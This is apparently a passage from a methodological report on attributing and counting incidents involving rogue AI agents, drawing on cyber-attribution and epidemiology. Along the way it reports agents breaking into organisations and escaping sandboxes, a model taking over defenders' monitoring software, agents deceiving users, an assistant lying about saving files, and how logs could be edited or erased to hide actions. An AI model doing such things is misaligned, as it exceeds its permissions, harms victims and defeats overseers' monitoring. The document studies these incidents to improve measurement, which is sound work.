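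The absence of a sign also has a likelihood ratio. In the example, 60% of undirected cases and 90% of human-directed ones lack fast adaptation, so its absence has a ratio of about 0.67. This is weak evidence of human direction, although Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that a slow response proves nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. If one in five earlier sightings had been undirected, the same three signs would give a probability of 78%. A suitable prior comes from sightings found in the same way. An attack on a bait server, where agents are very rare, needs a lower prior than a post that volunteers found by searching for the names of known agents. In the second case, the name has already raised the prior, so it can't count again as evidence.

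Shambaugh's verdict on MJ Rathbun is a rare public example with stated odds. He considered whether a person had posed as the agent, and cited as evidence for this an estimate that people were behind 54% of activity on Moltbook. He sensibly gave the estimate little weight, since it is a prior from a different population.

### Evidence with a common cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signs are independent within each explanation. Among human-directed cases, for example, those with activity at all hours should be no more likely than the others to adapt fast. That is doubtful, because an agent that nobody supervises from minute to minute can both post all night and respond quickly, even if a person ordered the operation beforehand.

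If timing adds nothing once the investigator knows about the fast adaptation, the two signs should count as one, with a ratio of 4. The total is then 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, and the probability falls from 23% to about 9%. The correct probability may lie in between. To find it, the investigator would have to measure how often fast adaptation occurs among cases that already show activity at all hours.

Evidence from a different kind of source is usually worth more than another sign of the same kind. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), a study of how governments and companies identify hackers, describes an investigation of break-ins at American government agencies that came to light in 1998. Investigators combined network traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. The images provided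 a separate check because a hacker who faked the network traces would not have altered the buildings.

For an agent, the operator's records can serve this purpose. Suppose the operator of the wiki account releases complete records in which nobody orders or approves the posts, and such records have a ratio of 100. Adding them raises the probability from 23% to about 97% in the first calculation, and from 9% to about 91% in the more cautious one. With evidence this strong, it matters less whether timing and adaptation count once or twice.

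### How to measure real ratios

Nobody has published reliable ratios for telling undirected from human-directed agents, but researchers could measure some of them. They could order one group of agents to misuse a test website, give another group a task that might lead them to misuse it without being told to, and count how often each sign appears in each group.

Such trials would need to be fairly large. If 24 of 40 undirected agents and 8 of 40 directed ones were active at all hours, the ratio would be 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 5.9. In the first calculation, that range alone would put the final probability between 13% and 36%.

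Real sightings would be a useful check when operators' records show whether an autonomous agent or a person was in control. But most of these cases come from companies that admitted running the agents, so ratios based on them may not apply to criminals. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurements as models change.

Until then, investigators have to rely on judgement. The three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) agreed that what an attacker produces is the best guide to whether an AI is acting autonomously. One sign is excessive thoroughness, such as disguising an entire codebase where a person would disguise one function. Another is great skill used for a trivial goal. The Hugging Face break-in, which agents carried out to learn how a test was scored, fits the second sign well.

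A human-directed agent can be as thorough as an autonomous one. Rid and Buchanan, writing before such agents existed, read wasted effort as a possible sign of a large organisation with confused lines of command. A sign's likelihood ratio therefore depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Opinions about how reliable a sign is shouldn't be treated as measurements.

### Ranking evidence by the cost of faking it

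Deceivers can make a ratio misleading by producing the sign on purpose. The following ranking starts with the evidence that is cheapest to fake.

| Evidence | What a deceiver would need |
|---|---|
| Names, emoji and an agent's claims about itself | A few seconds of typing |
| Working hours, pauses and habitual methods | A timer, or a prompt that describes the habits |
| Network addresses and servers | A rented or hacked machine in the right place |
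| The operator's message logs | Access to the operator's machine, and agreement with copies held elsewhere |
| Payment records at a bank or exchange | A real payment, or help from inside the institution |

Timing ranks near the bottom because activity patterns are, in Rid and Buchanan's words, "easy to fake", although investigators often use them as supporting evidence. Rid and Buchanan cite an American indictment of five Chinese officers whose control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, a schedule anyone could program.

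Investigators used to consider an attacker's methods hard to imitate, but AI has probably made it easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 public descriptions of five state-linked hacking groups and had it attack test networks in the style of each. In ten trials on a simulated company network, 55–80% of the techniques it used appeared in the official profile of the group it was imitating. This overlap doesn't show how often the imitation would fool an analyst. In eight of the ten trials, the model also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to control hacked machines, a technique none of the profiles mentioned. A shared habit like this could expose the imitation.

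Logs rank high as evidence because an outsider can't easily alter them, but an operator can. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines what OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun, leaves on its operator's computer. Its transcripts record the user's messages and the agent's actions, and separate files record scheduled runs, so an investigator can look for actions that no request preceded. But when one agent gives another a job, the second agent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the user, so someone who read only that transcript could mistake an agent's order for a person's.

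OpenClaw also keeps a separate log of the agent's actions. An action that appears in this log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has edited the transcript. But OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours. If MJ Rathbun's installation did this, the check was probably no longer possible when the operator came forward six days after the attack, although the transcript should have survived.

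The risk of forgery also limits how high a ratio can be. If one in twenty operators who had ordered the conduct could produce equally clean records, the ratio for clean records could not exceed 20. In the wiki example, the probability would then reach 85% rather than 97%. Records that two organisations keep separately justify a higher ratio because a forger would have to make both sets agree. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) reports that the evidence is normally divided in this way, with the victim seeing the harmful actions but not which company's model, session or account produced them.

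Operators have reasons to slant their accounts even if they forge nothing. A hobbyist may play down their own part to avoid blame, or exaggerate the agent's independence to get attention. A company may call the agent's actions unintended rather than approved when it faces a lawsuit, or claim that it was in control all along to reassure customers.

Outside investigators can feel some of the same pressure. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

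A high rank doesn't make evidence relevant to every question, since a bank record doesn't show who ordered a break-in.

### Established practice in attributing cyberattacks

Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, not simply solved or unsolved. They say certainty usually falls as investigators move from how the intruder got in to who was responsible and why. Certainty falls in a similar way with agents, and the hardest question is usually whether anyone approved what the agent did.

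Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan would probably object to the calculation above. Their paper "Attributing Cyber Attacks" argues that no technical routine can "formalise, calculate, quantify, or fully automate attribution", and that mathematical notation can hide a lack of insight. It recommends words of estimative probability, such as "likely", which make clear that a conclusion is partly a judgement.

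It is sensible to record a rough range as well as the words, and to note which ratios are guesses. The warning about false precision is fair, especially while the ratios are guesses, but two analysts might both write "probably human-directed" for the wiki account when one puts the chance that it is undirected at 23% and the other at 9%. Readers can see that disagreement if the numbers are recorded, and can use the listed ratios to trace it to whether each analyst counted timing and adaptation separately.

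Intelligence agencies have a more formal method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed for American analysts. The analyst makes a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each explanation. In a common version, ratings run from −2 to 2, and the analyst adds up only the negative ones. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

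Ignoring the positive ratings can favor an explanation that no sign supports. Suppose three signs fit an undirected agent very well and one fits it badly, with ratings of 2, 2, 2 and −2. If the same signs rate 0, 0, 0 and −1 for a human-directed agent, the method favors human direction, with a score of −1 against −2. The method also does not account for prior odds.

Little research supports the claim in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* that the procedure it describes is "surprisingly effective" and proven. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) noted in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that little was known about whether such techniques work or how analysts apply them.

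In one randomised experiment, fifty British intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a fictional detainee belonged to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics were in each. The analysts who used the method were much better than the others at recognising which characteristics were informative, but their estimates were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so. Their four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177%, compared with 154% in the other group.

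Simple arithmetic helped more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted figures of all fifty analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. So for sightings, it makes sense to keep the list of alternatives and the written reasons, replace the tally with likelihood ratios, and ask at least one other person.

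### Rules for recording a verdict

A record should contain a separate answer to each of the four questions. The wiki example in the table has two analysts and an operator who later releases its records.

| | 3 March | 20 March, with the operator's records |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the task? | Undetermined | A market-research company |
| Who chose the steps? | Probably a language model | A language model |
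| Who pays? | Undetermined | The company |
| Who can stop it? | Undetermined | The company |
| Probability that it is undirected | First analyst 23%; second analyst 9% | First analyst 97%; second analyst 91% |

Analysts must be allowed to answer "undetermined", or they will guess. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* sorts an agent's actions into those the user directly ordered, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those nobody can classify. A database might label a sighting "undirected" if the probability that it was undirected is at least 90%, "human-directed" if it is at most 10%, and "undetermined" in between. On 3 March, the first analyst's label would be "undetermined" and the second's "human-directed". The record should also keep the probabilities, because the labels alone make a moderate disagreement look like a categorical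 one.

The second analyst should work from the original evidence without seeing the first verdict. Rid and Buchanan recommend that in serious cases a separate team repeat the whole process, partly because investigators tend to find what they expect. Volunteers who have spent weeks hunting rogue agents may be too quick to conclude that they have found another. Once both verdicts are recorded, the analysts can discuss why their verdicts differ. If they can't resolve the difference, the average is a reasonable summary.

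Each entry also needs its reasons, including the prior, the ratios and any signs the analyst counted together. Someone who later learns that a clue was false, as Kaspersky did with Olympic Destroyer, can then remove it and recalculate.

Analysts should date each revision to a verdict and keep the earlier verdicts visible. If an analyst had overwritten Hugging Face's verdict of 16 July once OpenAI came forward, the earlier evidence would have looked better than it was.

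The date an investigation became public also matters, because operators and imitators read the news. Rid and Buchanan report that when Kaspersky exposed a Spanish-language spying operation called Careto in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour. If an agent goes quiet after publication, the publicity may be the only reason.

### Which error costs more

In a single incident, investigators who record a human-directed attack as undirected may stop looking for a culprit who is free to try again. The opposite error may send the police after a criminal who doesn't exist, while nobody alerts the agent's real operator, who could stop it. In either case, a victim should cut off the intruder's access, save the logs before they disappear and contact the company whose model may be involved. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, if the company can identify the account, it can warn the operator,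 shut the agent down and preserve evidence.

Other steps depend on the probability and on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that asking a company to search for a runaway agent wastes one hour if there is none, while failing to ask about a real one loses twenty. Asking is then worthwhile if the probability of a runaway agent is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, so either analyst's first estimate would justify it. But if falsely accusing the company in public of losing control does twenty times as much harm as staying silent about a real case, the accuser should wait until the probability reaches about 95%. The first analyst's final estimate of 97% would be enough, but the second's 91% would not.

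In a count, neither error is necessarily worse, and errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. The count should use the recorded probabilities rather than the responders' decisions, which were made for another purpose. If 100 sightings each have a 9% chance of being undirected, a responder might sensibly investigate them all, but only about nine are likely to be undirected. Entering all 100 as undirected would make the count far too high, and entering them all as human-directed would leave out those nine.

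## How misattribution distorts counts and growth rates

A database that publishes one label per sighting, without the probability behind it, will contain errors in both directions. These errors lower sensitivity, the share of truly undirected sightings that analysts label undirected, and specificity, the share of human-directed sightings that they label human-directed. Even if analysts score well on both, most of the sightings they label undirected can be wrong when undirected agents are rare.

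### A quarter with 1,000 sightings

Suppose volunteers collect 1,000 sightings in a quarter, 20 of which come from undirected agents. The volunteers give each sighting one of two labels, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. These numbers are invented.

| | Labelled undirected | Labelled human-directed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly undirected | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly human-directed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
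| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The volunteers' register lists 65 cases, more than three times the true number. Only 16 of the 65 are real, so the label "undirected" has a predictive value of about 25%. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives a standard medical example. If 1% of people have a disease and a test is right 95% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, only 16% of those who test positive are ill.

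Catching more of the undirected agents would hardly help. Even with perfect sensitivity, the register would contain 69 cases, of which only 29% would be real. To make half the cases real, the volunteers would have to raise specificity to about 98.4%, wrongly labelling only 16 of the 980 human-directed sightings.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards from the register to the true number. Let N be the number of sightings, T the number that are truly undirected, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The expected number of cases on the register, R, is the number of correct cases plus the number of false ones:

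R = Se × T + (1 − Sp) × (N − T)

Solving for T gives

T = [R − (1 − Sp) × N] / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, if none of the 1,000 sightings were undirected, the register would contain 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 cases, all of them false. Subtracting 50 from 65 leaves 15. Each undirected sighting adds 0.80 of a case on average but replaces a human-directed one that would have added 0.05, so it raises the count by 0.75. Dividing 15 by 0.75 gives 20 undirected sightings, which is the true 2%.

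Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the raw frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The correction fixes only the total and can't identify which 16 of the 65 cases are real.

It also depends heavily on the specificity. The next table shows what the volunteers would calculate from the same 65 cases if they guessed specificity slightly wrong.

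| Specificity assumed | Corrected number of undirected agents |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | −7 |
| 0.94 | 7 |
| 0.95 (correct) | 20 |
| 0.96 | 33 |
| 0.97 | 45 |

A wrong guess about sensitivity does less damage. Assuming 0.60 instead of 0.80 gives 27, and assuming 1.00 gives 16.

A negative estimate of the number of agents suggests that the assumed rates are wrong. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, advise analysts to discard any pair of rates that could not have produced the observed share of positives. Hledík, Polechová and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, used similar reasoning to set a lower bound on specificity without knowing who was infected. Slovakia had tested 3.6 million people in one weekend, and in the county with the lowest share of positives, only 100 of 34,307 tests were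 positive. Even if all 100 were false positives, the specificity had to be at least 99.6% after allowing for chance.

The same method works less well on the register. If all 65 cases were false, specificity would be 93.5%, or about 92% at worst after allowing for chance, so the volunteers couldn't rule out a specificity of 93%. A source that produces fewer cases would give a tighter limit, but only for its own kind of sighting, because labelling visits to a decoy server correctly doesn't guarantee labelling wiki posts correctly.

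### Measured error rates and very rare cases

Measuring the error rates is better than guessing them, but it requires many known cases. Suppose the volunteers try their procedure on 50 undirected and 200 human-directed cases that operators' records have settled, and it correctly classifies exactly 80% of the undirected cases and 95% of the human-directed ones. A formula from Rogan and Gladen's paper, which Edwards and colleagues reproduce, then gives the corrected count of 20 a standard error of about 23, so the 95% range runs from below zero to about 65.

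Nearly 80% of that uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from the specificity. With 2,000 known human-directed cases instead of 200, the standard error would fall to about 12, close to the 10 that would remain if the volunteers knew both rates exactly. They should therefore spend most of their effort on human-directed cases, which researchers can produce themselves by ordering agents to misbehave on a test site.

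Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticize Rogan and Gladen's correction because it often gives negative estimates and treats the error rates as certain. The second criticism applies to how people use the correction, since the formula allows for uncertain rates.

Edwards and colleagues' example, a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, shows how fragile the corrected estimate can be. Of 225 women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If none had, the corrected figure would have been nearly 6%, and if two had, it would have been below zero.

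A well-known coronavirus study had a similar weakness. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies and found 50 positives. They estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected, at least 50 times the number of reported cases. But their evidence on the test's specificity included two false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected. That is consistent with a false-positive rate above 1.5%, high enough to produce all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter took this uncertainty into account and estimated a range of 0 to 1.8%.

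If two of the volunteers' 1,000 sightings were undirected, the register would show 51.5 cases on average, compared with 50 if none were. Chance alone typically moves the total by about seven, so no correction could distinguish the two situations. The problem is worse for operatorless agents, because there may be none. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, analysts would record about one false case per 1,000 sightings. The first recorded case would need its own investigation, because no statistical adjustment could confirm it.

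### False growth and hidden growth

Constant error rates can distort a trend as badly as they distort a single count. The table follows two registers for a year, both with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. In the first, the number of undirected agents doubles every quarter while the number of sightings stays at 1,000. In the second, the number of undirected agents stays at 20, but sightings double every quarter because more people are looking.

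| Quarter | True cases, with 1,000 sightings | Register | Sightings, with 20 true cases | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 65 | 1,000 | 65 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 2,000 | 115 |
| 3 | 80 | 110 | 4,000 | 215 |
| 4 | 160 | 170 | 8,000 | 415 |

An eightfold rise in agents looks like a 2.6-fold one, while growing interest from volunteers looks like a 6.4-fold rise in agents.

The doubling time is the elapsed time multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. The first and last quarters are nine months apart. For the growing agents, the register gives 9 × 0.693 / ln(170/65), or about 6.5 months, when the true doubling time is three months. For the constant agents, it gives 3.4 months, although their number never doubles. Somebody comparing the two registers would wrongly conclude that agents were spreading about twice as fast in the place where their number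 was constant.

The growth in autonomous agents also seems to accelerate. Their doubling time, calculated from one quarter to the next, falls from 10 months to 6.5 and then to 4.8, because the roughly 50 false cases make up a shrinking share of the total. An analyst might look for a new model or technique to explain the acceleration, even though the true doubling time is three months throughout.

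Dividing the number of sightings labelled undirected by the total number of sightings shows whether agents have multiplied or only sightings have. The share labelled undirected rises from 6.5% to 17% in the first case but falls from 6.5% to 5.2% in the second. *On some fundamental challenges in monitoring epidemics* (Vasiliauskaite, Antulov-Fantulin and Helbing, 2022) likewise recommends comparing positive tests with the number of tests. But the share is reliable only if the new sightings resemble the old ones. If volunteers learn where agents tend to post, for example, the share will rise even though the agents haven't changed.

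The Rogan–Gladen correction would also recover 20 agents in every quarter if the analyst knew the error rates exactly. But with 8,000 sightings, it gives −88 agents if the analyst assumes a specificity of 0.94, and 125 if the analyst assumes 0.96. As a register takes in more human-directed sightings, its keepers need a more accurate estimate of how often they mistake such sightings for autonomous agents.

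Specificity can also change. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the 65 cases become 114, which looks like a doubling time of 3.7 months. This can happen even if analysts remain just as careful, because as more criminals leave their work to agents, more human-directed sightings will have the speed and flexibility that analysts associate with undirected ones.

Vasiliauskaite and colleagues describe a feedback loop in case counts that they call a "lock-in effect". If officials order more tests whenever they expect more cases, the extra tests produce extra false positives, which raise the forecast and lead to more tests. News coverage could inflate counts of rogue agents in a similar way, since a report of new cases attracts volunteers, who send in more sightings, some of which are wrongly counted as cases and lead to further reports.

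### Why missed cases do less harm to a growth rate

If the volunteers reported no false cases but missed a fifth of the undirected agents, the growing series would be 16, 32, 64 and 128. Every count would be too low, but the doubling time would be correct. Missing a constant share multiplies every count by the same number, which cancels out when one count is divided by another. False cases don't cancel because they are added to the count.

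Brinks, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiological measures for assessing the dynamics of the SARS-CoV-2-outbreak*, confirmed this in a simulated epidemic. When health authorities found only 10% of infections throughout, the cumulative count was 90% too low but the doubling time was correct. When the share they found changed over time, the doubling time was off by up to 20% on the dates the researchers checked. A larger change in detection would cause a larger error.

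Brinks and colleagues ignored false positives, which is reasonable for a laboratory test with very high specificity. Anyone who applies their conclusion to rogue agents assumes that analysts almost never mistake human-directed activity for undirected activity.

### A real series: reports of scheming on X

The best public series for trying out this reasoning covers a related subject, AI systems acting covertly or against their users' wishes. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of such behavior. They collected 3,391,950 posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event and removing experiments left 698 incidents.

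The first month had 65 incidents and the last had 319, a 4.9-fold rise. Possible reports rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue from this comparison that people posting more doesn't fully explain the rise in incidents.

A rough calculation suggests that a constant error rate can't explain the whole rise in incidents. If the scoring model wrongly accepted the same share of reports every month, that share can't have been much above 0.21%, because the first month's 65 incidents were only 0.21% of its reports. At that rate, the last month would contain about 111 false incidents and 208 real ones. A constant error rate would also mean that the true rise was steeper than it looks. For example, if half of the first month's incidents were false, real ones grew about eightfold.

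But if the share of reports wrongly accepted rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, that could explain the whole increase. Such a rise is plausible because the last month began less than two weeks after Moltbook opened, when dramatic screenshots of agents were popular and some people were staging them. The researchers instructed the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, but they acknowledge that some fakes may remain.

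The researchers checked the model against two human reviewers on 52 posts, and it agreed with the reviewers' consensus slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other. This shows that the model applied the scoring rules sensibly. But 52 posts are far too few to tell whether it wrongly accepted two or six reports in a thousand, and the researchers chose them partly to include examples of each behaviour. Rechecking a random sample of accepted incidents from each month would be more informative.

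The series also counts a broader range of incidents than rogue agents, including a chatbot that invented review queues and a coding assistant that lied about saving files. More of these would turn up simply because more people were using agents. The only incident to score 8 was MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh himself gave a 25% chance that a person had directed it, so a count weighted by probability would include even this case as only 0.75 of an incident.

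### Undirected agents that go uncounted

Analysts and victims also mislabel undirected agents as other things, such as spam on the German wiki or a hostile attack at Hugging Face. In the example with 1,000 sightings, four of the 935 sightings labelled human-directed are actually undirected agents. Someone who rechecked a random 100 of the 935 would find none of the four about 64% of the time, and might conclude that the volunteers missed nothing.

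Other agents are never sighted. PBS reports that when Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, two of the three said they had not detected the activity. If Anthropic had not told them, a register based on victims' reports would have contained at most one of the three break-ins. Correcting for labelling errors cannot recover agents that nobody noticed. If 100 undirected agents leave traces and volunteers find only 20, the Rogan–Gladen formula reduces the register's 65 cases to 20, but the other 80 remain unknown.

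Anthropic found the break-ins by searching its own records. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts believed to involve internet access, which led to three incidents. A wider search found a fourth, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic didn't discover it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A register ordered by date of disclosure would therefore list the earliest of the four incidents last.

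The wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic says this process found the four incidents again and no others as serious. Finding known incidents again is a good test of sensitivity, but four are too few to prove much, because a search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Specificity also matters at this scale. If Claude had wrongly reported one serious incident per 100,000 transcripts it reviewed, Anthropic would have had 92 false reports to check.

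### When a falling count means failing detection

Sensitivity is likely to fall if agents get better at passing for people. Suppose the number of undirected agents among 1,000 sightings again doubles every quarter and specificity stays at 0.95, but sensitivity halves each quarter.

| Quarter | True cases | Sensitivity | Correct cases | False cases | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.80 | 16 | 49 | 65 |
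| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.20 | 16 | 46 | 62 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.10 | 16 | 42 | 58 |

The register falls by a tenth while the number of agents grows eightfold. An analyst who applied the correction with the old sensitivity of 0.80 would see an even steeper false decline, from 20 to 11. With the right sensitivity, the formula gives 160, but it now divides by 0.05, so each additional case on the register adds 20 to the corrected count. If sensitivity fell to 0.05, the volunteers would label undirected and human-directed sightings "undirected" equally often. The register would then show about 50 cases however many agents there were, and the formula would divide by zero.

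Epidemiologists have studied the same problem. *Towards reduction in bias in epidemic curves due to outcome misclassification*, which uses coronavirus tests from Alberta and Philadelphia, finds that the true curve is steeper than the recorded one if sensitivity falls over time, and flatter if it improves. In one calculation, Alberta may have had almost 120 new cases on a day when it recorded 62. With rogue agents, sensitivity could rise as volunteers learn what to look for and fall as newer agents leave fewer clues. The count won't show which effect is larger without repeated measurements of sensitivity.

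METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to deceive. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look, but it never effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. However, an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in a register of documented incidents, so the finding is weak evidence about how many such agents there are.

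### Incidents, agents and actions

A count also depends on what its keepers treat as one case. The Hugging Face intrusion could enter a register in any of these ways:

| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Incidents | 1 |
| Organisations hacked | 5 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Recorded actions in the intrusion | About 17,600 |
| Messages and files on the board | More than 70,000 |

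The number of actions, spread over four and a half days, comes from the data-security company Cohesity. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* gives the figure of five organisations, Hugging Face and four others. Cohesity mentions only exposed login details for four other public services. If these are the same four, even the number of victims depends on whether exposed login details count as a hack.

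Counting incidents is useful for planning investigations, and counting affected organisations is useful for measuring harm. The rate at which agents behave like this is the number that did so divided by the number that had the chance. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 700 attackers were a small minority.

The choice can reverse a trend. In this invented year, every incident involves one agent taking 20 actions, except one incident in the third quarter that matches the Hugging Face intrusion.

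| Quarter | Incidents | Agents | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 120 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 160 |
| 3 | 9 | 708 | 17,760 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 240 |

Incidents rise steadily and double over the year. Between the third and fourth quarters, they rise by a third while the number of agents falls by 98%. Headlines about a surge in autumn and a collapse in winter could both be accurate, even though they describe the same swarm.

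Labelling errors also have a much larger effect on counts of agents or actions than on counts of incidents. An analyst who mistakes a swarm of 700 agents for a criminal's botnet undercounts incidents by one but agents by 700. The standard errors given earlier greatly understate the uncertainty when one judgment decides hundreds of labels, because they were calculated as if labelling errors were independent.

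Dividing a count of actions by a count of runs can overstate how often agents misbehave. In AISI's tests, agents broke bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Digital Trends reports the result as 19 actions across 122 runs, which is easy to misread as a rate of 16%, but several of the actions came from the same runs. Incidents and runs can differ too. Anthropic reported four incidents, but they covered at least seven runs, because in one of them, according to The Next Web, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

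### The report of "tens of thousands" of incidents

On 26 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took problematic steps. This is the largest public figure of its kind, but comparing it with the volunteers' dozen or so websites could give a misleading impression of rapid growth.

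The two figures cover very different kinds of events. The sources included internal tests and real-world events, failed and successful attempts, and exercises in which testers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. They also combined sandbox escapes with milder conduct, such as a model prompting itself. Most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies. The kind of count discussed here would include only incidents in which an undirected agent acted in the real world, and these may be a small part of the total.

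Mills also gives a rough denominator, saying that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour adds up. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, where Anthropic had made the task impossible without escaping. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. If the companies had made 500,000 runs, 20,000 incidents would average one for every 25 runs, though fewer runs would be affected if some produced several incidents.

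Some of the incidents may also be false alarms. An automatic monitor with a specificity of 0.95 would flag 25,000 of 500,000 runs even if every model behaved perfectly. The companies' monitors may be much better, and staff may already have removed the obvious errors. But a total in the tens of thousands is hard to interpret without knowing how many incidents a person has checked.

We can't measure growth from the figure, because it covers "recent months" and there is no earlier total to compare it with. Mills' sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands. That could happen because investigators read more old transcripts, even if no agent misbehaved again.

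## Keeping a trend series usable: lessons from disease and cyber monitoring

Public health agencies have long seen case counts rise when the disease itself had not become more common. A new test, a new definition or a burst of news coverage can cause this. In cybersecurity, counts can also rise because companies give the same group of hackers several names. The episodes below show how large these effects can be and how people corrected for them.

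### A faulty test: whooping cough in New Hampshire

In March 2006, a laboratory worker at a hospital in New Hampshire went to the staff clinic with a cough that had lasted three weeks. A PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect, came back positive for whooping cough. By early May the hospital had 34 suspected cases among its staff. It then began screening every employee for symptoms and testing those who had them. By June there were 134 suspected cases, 98 of them with a positive or unclear PCR result.

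The hospital also tried to grow the bacterium from 192 samples, and none produced it. These included samples from 27 of the 134 suspected cases, according to *Outbreaks of Respiratory Illness Mistakenly Attributed to Pertussis*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Culture gives no false positives, but it misses many real cases, especially late in the illness. Even if it caught only one real case in ten, there would be only about a 6% chance of 27 real cases all testing negative.

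The agency then retested 111 of the hospital's stored DNA samples, looking for two stretches of the bacterium's DNA instead of one. Only one sample contained both. Investigators interviewed 120 people with suspected infections, and 25 of them had never had a cough. By then the hospital had tested, treated and sent home 978 employees, given antibiotics to 1,311 of their contacts and vaccinated 4,524 people.

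The 98 positive PCR results were a tenth of the employees tested, so a test that wrongly flagged one person in ten could have produced all of them. Screening everyone with a cold made the problem worse by adding many people who were unlikely to have whooping cough. The same test may also have affected national figures. PCR accounted for 12% of confirmed American cases in 1997 and 44% in 2005, while the number confirmed by culture stayed about the same. Some of the national rise was probably real, since CDC also lists fading immunity and wider circulation of the bacterium among its causes.

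The agency's remedy was to culture samples from at least some patients in any suspected outbreak. Checking a few cases with a slow, reliable test can show whether a fast test is working on the rest.

### A changed definition: Hubei in February 2020

On 12 February 2020 the Chinese province of Hubei changed its definition of a COVID-19 case. It began to count patients who met clinical criteria even if they had no positive PCR test, *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* explains. China's total rose by more than 15,000 in a single day, according to *Review of Burden, Clinical Definitions, and Management of COVID-19 Cases*.

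Hubei's health commission reported the two groups separately. Of the province's 14,840 new cases that day, 13,332 had only a clinical diagnosis and 1,508 met the old definition. There had been 1,638 new cases the day before, so anyone who saw only the totals would have thought that new cases had risen ninefold overnight, even though the count under the old definition had fallen slightly.

Most earlier models of the Chinese epidemic stopped before 13 February. *Control strategies* continued to mid-March by treating that day as an outlier and changing one number in its model by hand. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* compared all seven editions of China's diagnostic criteria from the period and concluded that only the change behind the 13 February outlier needed a correction. An analyst can make such a correction only if the agency publishes the date and content of every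 change.

Combining registers that use different definitions causes similar problems. *Coronavirus Disease Case Definitions, Diagnostic Testing Criteria, and Surveillance in 25 Countries* found that 92% of the countries departed from the World Health Organization's definitions, and that 36% had no category for probable cases.

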